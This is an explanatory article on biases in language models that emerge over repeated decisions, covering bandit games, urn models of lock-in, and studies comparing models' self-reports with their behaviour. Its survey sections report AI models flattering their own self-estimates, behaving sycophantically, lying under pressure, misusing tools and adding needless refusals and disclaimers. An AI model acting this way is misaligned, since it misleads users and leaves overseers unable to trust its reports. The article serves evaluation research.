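# Detecting biases in language models that appear only over repeated decisions

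## What a bias that shows only over repeated decisions is

A language model can answer a question even-handedly when asked once, yet strongly favor one side when it makes forty decisions in a row. From the second decision onwards, the model works from a record of its own earlier choices and their results, and that record can skew its choices in ways that the question alone does not. Researchers look for these biases by giving a model a long series of linked decisions and examining the series as a whole. According to Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, the practical motive is that developers now build models into systems that make real decisions.

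### The model, its context and its history

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each word that could follow, which *Language models and psychological sciences* describes as a conditional probability. The prompt is the text that a person or a program gives the model. The context is all the input available to the model when it produces its next word, including the prompt, its own earlier replies and anything else the surrounding software has added.

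The software produces a reply by sampling, which means drawing the next word at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If a model gives option X 60% and option Y 40% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 55 to 45 at temperature 2, and at temperature 0 the model picks X every time. A tester who repeats a question at temperature 0 therefore cannot distinguish a model that leans 51 to 49 from one that leans 99 to 1.

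An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result as new text in its context. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) treats everything an agent does from start to termination (reading, writing, using tools) as one exploration. A step is one decision within a longer task, and a run is one complete sequence of steps that begins with nothing carried over from other runs. The history is the record of earlier actions and results that the model sees when it takes its next step.

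In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models a game with repeated choices. The prompt casts the model as a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y in each round and tries to find as many gold coins as possible. Before each choice, the prompt lists the history of earlier choices and their outcomes. For example, it might list a visit to X that yielded 100 coins, another to X that yielded nothing, and a visit to Y that yielded nothing. The model answers with one letter, and the software adds the outcome to the history before the next round.

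A model's behaviour is a set of probabilities P(a | x, h), one for each action a after each possible history h, given the prompt x. A single-answer test puts a question or scenario to the model once, with no history, so it samples only P(a | x, ∅), where ∅ is the empty history. Most questionnaires are tests of this kind. Asking the same question a thousand times from a fresh start gives a better estimate of P(a | x, ∅) but no direct information about the model's behaviour after other histories. In each round of the planet game, the model chooses one of two planets and receives either coins or nothing. Each round can therefore go four ways, so a model about to make its eleventh choice may face any of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, histories.

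The probability of a given run is the product of P(a | x, h) over all its steps, times the probability of each result. Each action becomes part of h at every later step, so a slight preference at the first step affects the first choice and changes which histories the model later encounters.

### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic departure of a model's choices from a stated reference, such as equal treatment or the best available policy. In one version of the planet game, Wang and colleagues set the chance of finding coins at 25% on both planets. Always flying to planet X then earns the same on average as alternating, 25 rewards per 100 rounds, and the three models collected between 24.6 and 25.4 at the strictest sampling setting. They therefore had no bias relative to the best available policy, but they were very far from an even split, which is the reference Wang and colleagues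 chose. Which reference matters depends on what the options represent, since a fixed preference for one planet is harmless but a fixed preference for one group of job applicants would not be.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) defines bias in individual models more narrowly, as an initial statistical preference for one option over an equivalent alternative. This excludes preferences that form during a run, which appeared in the paper's own experiments, so the broader definition is more useful here.

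Poor or lopsided choices can come from one-off errors, noise or lack of ability rather than bias. A one-off error is a single wrong answer that does not recur under the same conditions. Noise is the scatter that random sampling produces even when the chooser is fair: 40 fair coin flips split 23 to 17, or more unevenly, in about 43% of runs, so ruling out noise takes a statistical test. Lack of ability is more likely in long runs. *Improving Coherence and Persistence* warns that the growing context will eventually hit a limit or degrade an agent's long-range thinking. An agent that makes worse decisions of every kind after 500 steps has become less able, but it is biased only if its mistakes lean one way.

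Two models can perform equally well on a task and still have opposite biases. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which the model pumps up an imaginary balloon for rewards and loses them all if the balloon bursts. The models either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama-2-70 and its chat-tuned version had opposite habits but earned the same score, so a tester who recorded only the score would have missed the difference.

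Drift is a change in a model's behaviour during a run when the task does not call for one. Many tasks do call for change. When Wang and colleagues raised the chance of coins on X to 75% and left Y at 25%, a good player should have moved towards X as the results came in, and a model that does so is learning rather than drifting.

### How a bias can escape single answers

A bias can go unnoticed in single answers because it is small and compounds over many steps, appears only after certain histories, emerges late in a run, or arises only when models interact.

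A bias can compound even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model shortened a text by 2% each time it retold it. Hardly anyone would notice after one retelling, but after 50 the text would be 64% shorter. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 retellings, in which each model received the text the previous one had written, and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The distributions of these properties later in the chain often differed significantly from those after the first retelling, which is the only one a single-answer test covers.

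In other cases the bias is absent at the start and appears only after particular histories. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports an example in small models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the models' most probable output was the identical call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text. The error message had little influence, though in a code-repair task it made the models slightly less likely to repeat the program that had caused it. A test with an empty history could not have found this bias, because there would have been no failed call to repeat.

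A history can also be a set of short notes instead of a full transcript. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models wrote such notes from earlier messages in which a user wanted empathy or critical feedback, then judged unrelated work with the notes in context. This work included 992 incorrect mathematical solutions that the prompt presented as the user's own. The notes could make a model sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) or too critical of sound work. The reference for comparison was the same model's judgement of the same item without notes, so the shift can be attributed to the notes.

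The evidence for changes that come late is weaker in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), which follows one model through one session of 86 turns. Ordinary task performance was the most common type of response until roughly turn 30, and near the end two other types alternated as the most common. This may be drift, but the user's requests also changed (by turn 51 the user had recast the model's provider as a hypothetical "company X"), so the model may have been responding to different requests. One session also cannot show how often the pattern would recur.

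Ashery and colleagues studied such a bias in interacting models. They paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for naming the same letter. In one test with two letters, M and Q, agents with empty memories showed no significant preference (p = 0.11, which does not rule out a slight one). By the third interaction, a preference had appeared. After two failed rounds, in which the pair had played M and Q and then Q and M, an agent chose M with probability 0.848. When every M and Q in that history was swapped, it chose Q with probability 0.451. An unbiased agent would have the same probability in both cases. Populations then tended to settle on the favored letter.

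That asymmetry is present in each agent, so a tester could expose it in a single agent by giving it a scripted history, which is one the tester writes. But the tester would have to know which history to write. When the agents interact, they generate the relevant histories without anyone having to guess them.

### Directional bias and lock-in

Lopsided runs can come from two different processes. With a directional bias, the model favours the same option in run after run. With lock-in, early chance results fix each run on one option, so the favoured option differs between runs.

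The standard mathematical model of lock-in is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, attributes the model to George Pólya, who used it to study the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Pemantle also notes that the name "lock-in" for the urn's behaviour comes mainly from economics.

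If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After another red it is 3/4. The probability of drawing 40 reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 40/41 = 1/41. The probability of 40 heads in a row with a fair coin is about one in a trillion.

The probabilities of the other totals follow in the same way. Any particular order of k red and 40 − k black draws has probability k!(40 − k)!/41!, and there are 40!/(k!(40 − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/41 for every k, so all totals from 0 to 40 reds are equally likely. In 22 of these 41 totals (0 to 10 reds and 30 to 40 reds), one colour comes up at least 30 times. This happens in about 54% of runs, compared with about 0.2% for 40 independent fair choices, even though each colour gets half the draws over many runs.

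Now start the urn with two red balls and one black, which builds in a directional bias towards red. The probability of k reds in 40 draws becomes (k + 1)/861, and the comparison looks like this:

| Process, 40 choices | Average share of red | Runs with 30 or more red | Runs with 30 or more black | All lopsided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Urn, one red and one black | 50% | 27% | 27% | 54% |
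| Urn, two red and one black | 67% | 46% | 8% | 54% |

The two urns produce exactly the same proportion of lopsided runs, so counting such runs cannot reveal a directional bias. Comparing how often each colour wins over many runs can reveal it. Pooling every choice from every run hides the lopsidedness of individual runs, so the evenly started urn looks like a fair coin.

Both patterns appeared when Wang and colleagues ran each of their models 200 times, for 100 rounds a run, on the two equally good planets. A player who flipped a fair coin would practically never give one planet 80 or more of the 100 visits, and Pólya's urn would do so in about 42% of runs. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek did so in 97% of runs, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. DeepSeek showed lock-in at a moderate setting, where its visits averaged about 50 to 50 across runs but the spread between runs was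 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.5. Gemini-2.5 showed a directional bias as well as lock-in at the strictest setting, where it averaged 61 to 39 in favour of X.

The models almost always chose X first, so a single-answer test would have made DeepSeek look strongly biased towards X, although it was not over whole runs.

The length of a run also limits what an experimenter can conclude from it. In a variant that Bernard Friedman introduced in 1949, each draw adds a number of balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of red eventually returns to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, but this can take a very large number of draws. If that urn starts with one ball of each colour, about 96% of runs of 40 draws will consist of a single colour. An experimenter who stopped after 40 draws would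 record almost total lock-in, even though the process eventually reverses it.

### From vignettes to repeated tasks

This line of research grew out of psychology. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 12 vignettes, short scenarios from classic experiments on human reasoning. The model answered six correctly, and all 12 of its answers were ones a person might give. Binz and Schulz distrusted the result because the scenarios were famous enough to have been in the training text and small edits to them changed the answers. In a well-known puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, GPT-3 correctly named A and 7, but it named A and K when the same cards came in a different order.

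Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to tasks that a program generates trial by trial, adding the model's choices and their results to the prompt. In one task, the prompt gave GPT-3 four results from two options, and GPT-3 then chose between the options either once or six times. It did better than human subjects overall, but it tended to pick the option that had appeared more often, even when there was no reason to. They suspected that this came partly from training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. The same explanation would fit the tool-using models that repeated their failed calls.

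*CogBench* (2024) turned such tasks into a standard battery of seven experiments and tested 35 models on ten measures of behaviour. Nearly all the well-known models outscored people on the two-option task while exploring very little, mostly by sticking with the option that had looked best so far. These models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, so their scores are now of historical interest. *CogGym* (2026) aims to compare human and machine cognition on a large scale.

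## Single-answer tests and how well they predict behaviour

Researchers still use single questions as well as repeated tasks, partly because single questions cost so little. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) put 30,000 tests to 20 models and spent less than $800 on model access for the whole project. Several groups have now measured both a model's single answers and its later behaviour to see whether the answers predict the behaviour.

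### Questionnaires and stated preferences

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements that the respondent rates for agreement, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Research on language models most often uses questionnaires that measure the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The tester reverses the score of any statement that describes the opposite of a trait, then averages the ratings for each trait. With a model, the tester can also present each statement many times, using a new conversation each time. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this with 300 items, 30 times each.

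Stated-preference items deal directly with behaviour rather than traits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models estimate, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back.

Psychologists want such a test to be reliable (it gives the same result when repeated) and valid (it measures the intended trait). Language models do well on reliability. Contreras's statements fell into five groups (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity), and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items in a group agree, was at least 0.93 out of 1. But a model that gave the same stock description of a helpful assistant every time would also be perfectly reliable, regardless of how it later behaved.

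### Scenario batteries for cognitive biases

In a scenario battery, the model makes a decision instead of describing itself. The tester poses the same decision under matched conditions, with and without a feature that should be irrelevant, and compares the answers. One of Malberg and colleagues' tests is for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The model plays a marketing manager who must choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new phone package, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the model is also asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Many benchmarks of social bias also rely on single prompts.

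In its most common form, the bias score is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the answer in the control version, a₂ is the answer in the treatment version, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. A move from 40% to 80% towards a high anchor would score 0.5.

Malberg and colleagues wrote templates for 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill them in for 200 management scenarios, five times for each combination of bias and scenario. Across the 20 models, anchoring averaged 0.39 and the framing effect, in which a choice changes with the way the same facts are presented, averaged 0.41. Only two of the 30 biases ran strongly in the opposite direction from the human bias. An agent that answered at random averaged about zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any model (0.32 to 0.41). A large score on one test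 can therefore be noise, and only signed averages over many tests are evidence of a bias. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 45 models and found answers consistent with the tested biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used Malberg and colleagues' benchmark to test whether reasoning reduces bias. Reasoning models generate working text before they answer, and a developer can request more or less of it. Kraishan took 30 scenarios, five for each of six biases, and had seven models answer each version ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning (their measured bias was 0.031 higher, p = 0.157), and the size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as the working text grew. Kraishan requested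 up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working text, but the range tested was narrower because GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

The direction of the biases agrees less well with the original results. Anchoring again matched the human direction, at +0.16 on Kraishan's scale from −1 to 1, but framing, which had also matched it in the original study, was reliably reversed, at −0.34. Kraishan's study used newer models, averaged ten answers for each score instead of relying on one, and had only five scenarios per bias. Kraishan could not determine which of these differences explains the reversal, and wording may matter too.

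One of the six biases, escalation of commitment, arises over repeated decisions, when people keep investing in a failing course because they chose it earlier. The battery tests for it by describing the earlier commitment in the prompt. The model never made that choice itself, so the test leaves out any effect of acting, seeing a bad result and deciding again. Using this test, Kraishan found a slight tendency in the opposite direction to the human bias, but it was not reliable across the five scenarios.

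### Self-description set against conduct

Unlike scenario batteries, which at least require a model to make a decision, questionnaires collect only its description of its own behaviour. The obvious check is to compare that description with what the model does.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then tasks that psychologists have linked to those traits in people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a test of implicit bias, it paired names typical of two social groups with good or bad words. To test honesty, they asked the model how confident it was in a factual answer, then asked again when it reviewed that answer. To test sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma before and after reading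 a user's contrary opinion.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of all its associations in the expected direction. When Han and colleagues instructed models to play an agreeable character, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67).

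Human personality traits may be the wrong vocabulary for language models, so Contreras wrote self-report items about habits that models are known for, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered these items and wrote 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. The average correlation (r) between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but that estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

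Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, brought the two kinds of test closer together by deriving the behavioural test from the questionnaire. They began with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that made sense as advice. For example, they turned "I try to put myself in his shoes" into a statement about recommending that people do so. From the 155 statements they generated 2,262 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

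Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports, using only scenarios on which people disagreed so that a model could not simply give the socially accepted answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Random variation is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because a model's 20 answers to the same scenario usually agreed more than 90% of the time, even where people split evenly. But the study still treats a single reply as behaviour, so it compares two kinds of single-answer test.

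These comparisons between models leave open whether a model's self-reports can indicate the situations in which it tends to go wrong. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They asked each model to estimate how often it would show a behaviour in each situation, then correlated the estimates with the measured rates. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model was shown the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than either, with a correlation of 0.53.

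So the models had some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but little that was specific to themselves. Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, they gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies had not tested self-report fairly. Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific acts, with correlations rarely above 0.20 (4% of the variance). Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with little to connect them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore varied both the questionnaire and the conversation, using 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

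Questionnaires adapted from the theory of planned behaviour are an alternative to the Big Five. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure around it and whether they feel able to do it, and the intention leads to the act. The items name the act and its setting, for example "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

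For each model and task, Kocielnik and colleagues collected about 54 pairs of questionnaire ratings and task behaviour. They varied the temperature, the random seed, the standing instructions and the policy in the questionnaire, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They calculated the correlation between ratings and behaviour within each model. They did not instruct the model in the prompts to act consistently with its ratings.

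When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific questionnaire predicted behaviour at human levels, with an average correlation of 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks. The Big Five correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks, even when the researchers picked the best trait for each. Of 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait, three gave a significant correlation, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Task-specific questions therefore predicted behaviour much better, at least while the answers remained in the conversation.

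The effect of moving a task to a new conversation differed greatly across the four tasks. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the shared conversation and in the separate one.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
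| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Honesty kept most of its correlation. The card game's correlation was already small, and its drop was not significant. For sycophancy the correlation disappeared, and the last column shows why. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between settings (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not. In a shared conversation, the questionnaire and the ratings are already in the history when the task begins, and the models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just rated. So the correlation of 0.47 came largely from the questionnaire changing the behaviour it was meant to predict.

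The implicit bias result was stable in both settings, but the relationship was reversed. Models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. They suggest that training shaped both the statements and the sorting. The honesty result is more provisional because the two policies in that task were not opposites and ruled out one of the checks the researchers ran elsewhere.

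The correlation also varied widely between models. Over all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. To see whether a fixed identity would help, the researchers gave the models 30 character descriptions. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but none of the other nine models recovered a positive link with behaviour, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a model a persona may therefore make it describe itself consistently in that role without changing how it acts.

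### Looking for the disposition inside the model

If a single disposition to take risks produced both the questionnaire answers and the choices, altering it inside the model should change both. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in four small models whose internal workings can be inspected. While a model processes text, its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list, called a direction, to that state and observes how the output changes. The researcher can apply the same change while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game.

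They built directions in several ways and tested them on two risk questionnaires and two games, the card game and the balloon game that *CogBench* also includes. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but shifted behaviour in the games in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game shifted behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on questionnaire answers. Directions built from explicit instructions to take or avoid risks seemed to shift both. But much of their effect on the games came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, and only 32% of the effect remained after the researchers removed these cues.

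The directions that moved self-report were nearly at right angles to those that moved behaviour, so shifting self-report hardly affected behaviour, and vice versa. By combining two directions, the researchers made a model report caution while taking more risks, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts. This is stronger evidence that self-report and behaviour are largely separate than a low correlation, which could arise merely because a questionnaire and a game put the model in different states. The evidence covers only risk-taking in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models may be organised differently.

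In people, too, broad traits predict particular risky choices only weakly. A general factor accounts for only part of people's risk-taking, which varies from one domain to another. The steering results suggest that the models' risk-taking also varies between tasks. A steering direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so the models' choices in the card game and the balloon game did not seem to come from a common appetite for risk.

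### Behaviour after the first reply

Most of the behaviour in these comparisons consists of one or two replies. Blandfort and Pawar also included longer agent tasks. Models differed most from one another on these tasks, so there was the most variation for self-predictions to capture. Yet even when models saw the opening of each task, their self-predictions on two of these evaluations correlated with behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. This may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

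Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how much a test of only the first reply misses. They tracked 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body, in four models from 2024. Each model held 960 five-turn conversations with a simulated user. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five. This could happen even if a model's tendencies stayed the same throughout the conversation, since a behaviour with a constant 10% chance in every turn would make 76% of its first appearances in turns two to five. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a human-like reply was more likely when the previous reply had been human-like. The earlier reply could have influenced the later one, or some conversations could invite such replies throughout.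 A separate experiment with 1,101 people confirmed that they saw a model as more human-like when it showed these behaviours more often.

### What a poor match shows

When self-report and behaviour disagree, the questionnaire may be invalid. Contreras's 300 items included both plain statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies, and the 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (r = −0.07). The two formats therefore cannot both be good measures of those tendencies, regardless of how the models behave.

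A questionnaire may also fail to predict behaviour because the behavioural task gives a different result each time. The highest correlation one can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Contreras's human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about 0.78. Noise in the ratings therefore cannot explain the observed correlation of −0.14. For sycophancy, however, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that a model's sycophancy in one setting did not predict its sycophancy in the other, so there may have been no stable tendency for a self-report to match.

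Both measures can also be sound but measure different things, as the steering experiments suggest for risk-taking. A tester can narrow down the explanation by repeating each measure in fresh conversations and adding a second task for the same tendency. If the questionnaire and the tasks each give consistent results, but the questionnaire disagrees with the tasks, they probably measure different things. If the two tasks disagree, the tester has no single behaviour to predict. Self-reports can mislead even when they have a stable relationship to behaviour. With implicit bias, a tester who took them at face value would have judged the most stereotyped responses to be the fairest.

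## Repeated choices with random rewards: bandits, card decks and slot machines

A model's description of itself is an uncertain guide, so researchers who study repeated decisions usually set the model a task and record every choice. The simplest such task is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A bandit has two or more options, called arms, and each arm pays out with a probability that the player doesn't know. The player sees only the result of the arm it chose. In each round it can exploit, by choosing the arm that has paid best so far, or explore, by trying another arm to learn more about it. The planet game that Wang and colleagues used is a bandit with two arms.

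### Why equal arms make a clean test

A player who keeps choosing the arm that pays more may simply have learned well, but when both arms pay 25% of the time, there is nothing to learn that would justify a lasting preference. One arm may do better over the first ten rounds by luck, but over many runs this happens equally often for each arm. A lasting preference must therefore come from how the model responds to the prompt or to its own history. Such a preference doesn't affect the score, so the experimenter has to look at the choices.

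The descriptions of the arms must also be equivalent, which is harder to arrange. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that text labels on the arms bias a model's exploration, because models learn from their training text to associate some words with higher rewards. Negative rewards also led to substantially more exploration than equivalent positive ones. A model can therefore behave differently in two games with the same best policy if one pays 0 or 100 coins and the other takes away 100 coins or none.

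An experimenter can cancel the effect of a label by swapping the labels in half of the runs. In Wang and colleagues' published prompt, Planet X comes before Planet Y, so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for the letter X.

### How a first choice became a fixed policy

Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 at four combinations of temperature and top-p. With top-p, the software samples only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. The settings were strict (temperature 0, top-p 0.5), moderate (temperature 1, top-p 0.5), default-like (temperature 1, top-p 1) and exploratory (temperature 2, top-p 1). The moderate setting adds little randomness when there are two possible answers, because one of them will usually have a probability of at least 50%, and a top-p of 0.5 then removes the other. So only the default-like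 and exploratory settings really tested whether randomness would break up the lopsided runs.

It did so only in part. At the exploratory setting, Gemini-2.5 averaged an even split between the planets and DeepSeek averaged 44 to 56 in favour of Y, but the spread between runs was still 0.36 for Gemini-2.5 and 0.37 for DeepSeek. The spread was 0.18 for people in an earlier experiment and would be 0.05 for a fair coin.

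The models got stuck on one planet because they rarely left after a visit that gave no reward. At the strict setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of unrewarded visits and GPT-4.1 after 9%, and they almost never switched after a reward. About 75 of every 100 visits give no reward, so a 3% rate means about two switches in a whole run. In about two thirds of runs, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 kept to a single planet after a warm-up period. GPT-4.1 did so in 33% to 43% of runs.

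Wang and colleagues conclude that the models amplified the effect of option order into a stubborn policy. The order may well explain the first choice and the average lean towards X in Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1. But it doesn't determine which option a run ends up favouring, as DeepSeek showed at the moderate setting, where its choices averaged out evenly between the options.

When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the same rigidity did little harm. At the strict setting the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 collected 73 and 74 rewards per 100 rounds, compared with an average of 75 for a player who always chooses X. Choosing Y earns half a reward less per round on average, and the reward rates never change, so a player with enough evidence is right to stay with X, although Wang and colleagues criticise the models for rarely re-checking Y. X was both the better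 planet and the one the models tended to try first. Without a matched condition in which Y gave more rewards, we can't tell how well the models would have recovered from a bad first choice.

At the exploratory setting, Gemini-2.5's total reward fell to 50, the same as random choice would earn. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but they report that around 2% of answers were invalid, which could directly account for the loss of only about two rewards per run.

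### A learning model and what its fit can prove

To explain these patterns, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model that psychologists use for people and animals. It gives each arm a value Q, the player's running estimate of what that arm pays. After each round, the value of the chosen arm moves part of the way towards the reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is 1 for coins and 0 for nothing, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far Q moves. The value of the other arm stays the same. The player then chooses arm A with probability

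P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player comes closer to always choosing the arm with the higher value. β is fitted to the player's choices and is separate from the temperature setting in the sampling software.

Suppose both arms start at Q = 0.5 and α is 0.1. One reward on A raises its value to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, so the two arms now differ by 0.05. A player with β = 3 then chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.15)), or about 54%. For a player with β = 50, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2.5)), or about 92%. Both players have learned the same amount from the reward, but the one with β = 50 responds much more strongly to the small difference in value.

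In the game with equal arms, the fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22) and β was 5, the maximum Wang and colleagues allowed. With unequal arms, the learning rates were somewhat higher (0.17 to 0.33) and β was again close to 5, except for Gemini-2.5 at the exploratory setting, where it was 0.93. If these values are taken at face value, the models revise their estimates of the arms slowly but follow even small differences between them, so a little early luck can determine their choices for the whole run.

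The starting values also matter. Wang and colleagues set both to 0, so once an arm has given a reward, its value stays above 0 however often it fails afterwards, while an arm that has never given one stays at 0. A player with a very high β would therefore never switch away from the first arm that gave a reward. If both values had started at 0.5, repeated failures would have lowered the chosen arm's value below the untried arm's and made the player switch.

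The cap on β is a serious weakness of the fit. With β = 5, a player who values one arm near its true payout of 0.25 and the other at 0 chooses the preferred arm only about 78% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed with the same arm after 97% of failures, which would require a β of about 14 at those values. Wang and colleagues argue that the ceiling reflects genuinely deterministic choice, but they concede that they may have fitted the wrong kind of model.

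Even a close fit would not show what mechanism produced the choices. A player who ignores rewards and repeats its last choice 97% of the time would also choose the same arm many times in a row. The equations have no term for such a habit, so fitting them can only capture it through α and β. The equations also give both arms an equal chance of being chosen first, whereas the models nearly always chose X. To separate habit from learning, an experimenter has to vary how often an action appears in the history independently of how much reward it earned.

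### Habit, greed and weak exploration

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with scripted histories of a ten-button bandit, which they showed to three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They generated each history from random choices, repeated its last action up to 100 times, and recorded which button the model chose next. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button paid poorly. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and tended to choose the button with the best results so far. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test, so their one-planet runs could come from either a habit of repeating frequent choices or a preference for the option with the best results so far.

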